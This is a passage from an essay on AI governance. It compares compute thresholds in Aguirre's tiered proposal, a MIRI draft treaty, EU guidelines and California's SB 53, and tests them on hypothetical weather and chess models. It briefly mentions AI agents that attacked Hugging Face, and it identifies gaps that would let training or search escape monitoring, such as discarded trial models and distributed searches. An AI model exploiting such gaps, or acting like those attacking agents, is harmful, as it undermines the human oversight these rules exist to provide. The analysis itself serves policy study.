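The regulation gets stricter with each of three properties: autonomy, generality and expert-level ability. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, matches experts but is neither autonomous nor general. A system strong in one property would need no permission for training, though national authorities might require evidence of safety before people used it. A system strong in two would need registration, a safety case and independent audits. For a system strong in all three, a government would have to approve the developer's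 safety plan before training began.

Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if nobody could show they had been careless. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or provably safe. He adds absolute limits of 10^27 FLOP on the compute behind any output and 10^20 FLOP per second on a system's running speed. Governments would require reports starting at 10^25 FLOP.

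Liability addresses the risk of greater harm, while the absolute limit also makes an accidental general system less likely. Aguirre recognises that a narrow system isn't always safe, and suggests treating an expert virology system more strictly even if it only answers questions. He also warns that pushing very hard on one of the three properties tends to increase the others. He gives no experiment to support this, and AlphaGo Zero, which became far better than people at Go without learning anything else, is evidence against it for at least some narrow tasks.

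Regulators would have trouble deciding which systems count as general. Aguirre calls AlphaGo narrow but lists MuZero, a later DeepMind program, as strongly general. DeepMind used the same MuZero method for Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari games, but trained a separate network for each. A regulator who judged the network would put MuZero's chess program in a lower tier than a regulator who judged the method.

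### A draft treaty with a much lower limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty by four researchers at MIRI. It aims to stop work towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban any training above 10^24 FLOP, less than the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

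To train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data and use only approved techniques. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to agree in writing before training started. The treaty's technical body could examine saved copies of the model and pause the training if it found worrying abilities. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers would need no permission.

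The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, 10^22 operations would take about a week and 10^24 would take two years, so secret training on an unmonitored cluster would be slow.

Of these rules, the draft treaty most directly addresses the claim that giving a specialised AI more computing power could accidentally create a general one. Scher and colleagues want it to prevent superintelligence from being created by accident as well as on purpose. Inspections during training could also catch a partly general system that appeared midway through a long search and that the developer might otherwise overlook.

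The draft does not automatically exempt specialised systems from the limit. It permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as the research doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. Training above 10^24 FLOP for such an application would still need a separate exemption. The technical body could grant one for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities its director considered safe, but the United States or China could veto it. Requiring an exemption makes sense given the concern about harm, because a system for designing viruses would not qualify merely by being narrow.

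### A weather model and a chess model

Suppose a weather service trains a forecasting model and a games company trains a chess model, each with just over 10^25 FLOP, more than thirty times the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero.

| Rule | Compute lines (FLOP) | What else matters | Result for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23; extra duties above 10^25 | What the model can do | Not covered |
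| SB 53 | 10^26 | Broad data and a general design | Not covered |
| 2023 order (revoked) | 10^26; 10^23 for biology | Biological training data | Not covered |
| Aguirre's proposal | Reports from 10^25; ban above 10^27 | Autonomy, generality, intelligence | Legal, but the developer must report it |
| Draft treaty | Approval from 10^22; ban above 10^24 | Exemptions for safe activities | Illegal without an exemption |

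The draft treaty encourages climate modelling, so the weather service would have a good case for an exemption. The games company would have to persuade the director that chess is safe, which should be easy, but either government could still use its veto. AlphaGo Zero would also have needed the inspectors' approval.

Neither model is likely to become general by accident, because its data and outputs are so limited. But a fault in the forecasting model could lead a city not to evacuate before a hurricane, which is far more harmful than the lost game that a fault in the chess model would cause. The EU guidelines exclude both models because neither is general, regardless of how much depends on their answers.

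The result could also change if the games company made its model explain its moves in English. The model would then generate text, so it would meet the EU's criterion, and the company would have to show that the model could still do only a narrow set of tasks. That would be much harder if the training data had included millions of web pages.

### Better algorithms and fixed limits

In 2023 the AI researcher François Chollet compared limits on the size and compute of AI models to limits on the number of transistors in electronics. He called the AI limits pointless, predicted they would not age well, and thought governments should regulate harmful applications instead.

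Improvements in algorithms support the prediction that compute limits will age. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a system that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed sevenfold by itself, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Aguirre agrees that a compute limit might not stay useful for long if such savings also apply to the most capable systems.

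Governments can lower the threshold as algorithms improve. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust its 10^25 threshold when technology changes, and the treaty's director could change a threshold immediately for thirty days in an emergency. But a threshold that fell threefold every year would eventually cover home computers, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those. They therefore propose restricting research into more efficient ways to train general AI, although they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. A falling threshold would also cover more specialised systems each year, making exemptions for them more important.

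Newsom raised a different objection in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with the same 10^26 threshold. He asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation or on a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that compute thresholds are the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation, and in 2025 Newsom signed SB 53. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not seen in existing ones, so a law based only on known risks might come too late. Compute works reasonably well for deciding which general models deserve a closer look, but it works badly for specialised systems, because a small one in a dangerous field can pose a greater risk than a huge one that plays chess.

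### Compute spent after training

The compute thresholds in the EU guidelines and SB 53 count only the compute used in training. They would not capture the extra ability that models gained in AISI's hacking tests when they could use more tokens. They would also never apply to the amplifier program, however long it ran, because it has no training stage.

A developer can set a compute budget for each question, but a law that does so has to define which computation counts toward a question. Aguirre proposes counting every calculation that could have affected an output, including training, data preparation and the work of other AIs, back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, so this rule would combine most of their compute. If a small model learned from a larger model's answers, the larger model's total would also count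 toward the small model's. A system running at the maximum speed Aguirre proposes would reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months, even without counting its training.

This rule still has a gap, because Aguirre does not count trial models that people discard by their own judgement. A firm could train a thousand networks, have an engineer pick the best and report only the compute used to train that one, even though choosing the best of a thousand is itself a search.

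Somebody would also have to collect these numbers. Aguirre suggests building meters into AI chips and having the chips stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. One of their methods is to connect chips with slow cables, since training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Slow cables would do little to stop a search like AutoML-Zero, in which each machine can test programs separately. Even if each of its 10,000 processor cores performed a hundred billion operations a second, together they would have only about a fifteenth of the computing power that triggers monitoring under the treaty.

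Scher and colleagues accepted this weakness partly because the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence just by being run. They warned that the problem would get harder if governments waited. A year later, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were already finding better ways to train smaller language models, so a treaty signed now would need stronger controls on running existing models than their draft contains.

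### Whether limits could encourage generality

Some people fear that limits on compute would make general AI more likely. *Compute and size limits on AI are the actual danger*, a forum post written after the veto of SB 1047, treats abstraction as a form of compression. It argues that good abstractions are hard to find, so a system with room to grow will usually store more patterns similar to those it already has. A system that cannot grow but keeps encountering new situations has to find deeper patterns. The post suggests that human brains developed this way because walking upright limited the width of the hips, and therefore the size of a baby's head. A strict limit on AI might push developers towards systems that invent rules instead of storing examples, and these systems might then improve uncontrollably.

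The post is, in its own words, "rather controversial and not very well researched", but the theory of learned optimisers includes a similar argument that limited size favours compact procedures over memorised answers. The experiments so far mostly suggest the opposite. GPT-3 was more general than the smaller models in its family, and larger versions of AdA adapted better to new tasks. Compute is also expensive, so companies already have a strong reason to look for efficient methods. Limiting training compute also doesn't limit a network's size, because a developer can train a large network briefly or a small one for a long time.

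Aguirre expects limits to have the opposite effect, with companies focusing on smaller and more specialised systems. Much would depend on how the rule is written. If it counts only compute, developers gain most from methods that get more ability out of each calculation, and such methods may well be general. If the rule does not cover narrow systems, as in the EU, developers also have a reason to keep their systems narrow.

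The fear is more serious for the draft treaty, which bans large training runs, than for the EU's rules or SB 53, which allow them but attach duties. The treaty's restrictions on research partly address this, but it would leave existing AI chips in use. If researchers found a much more efficient method anyway, a country that abandoned the treaty could immediately use it with a hundred or a thousand times the permitted compute.
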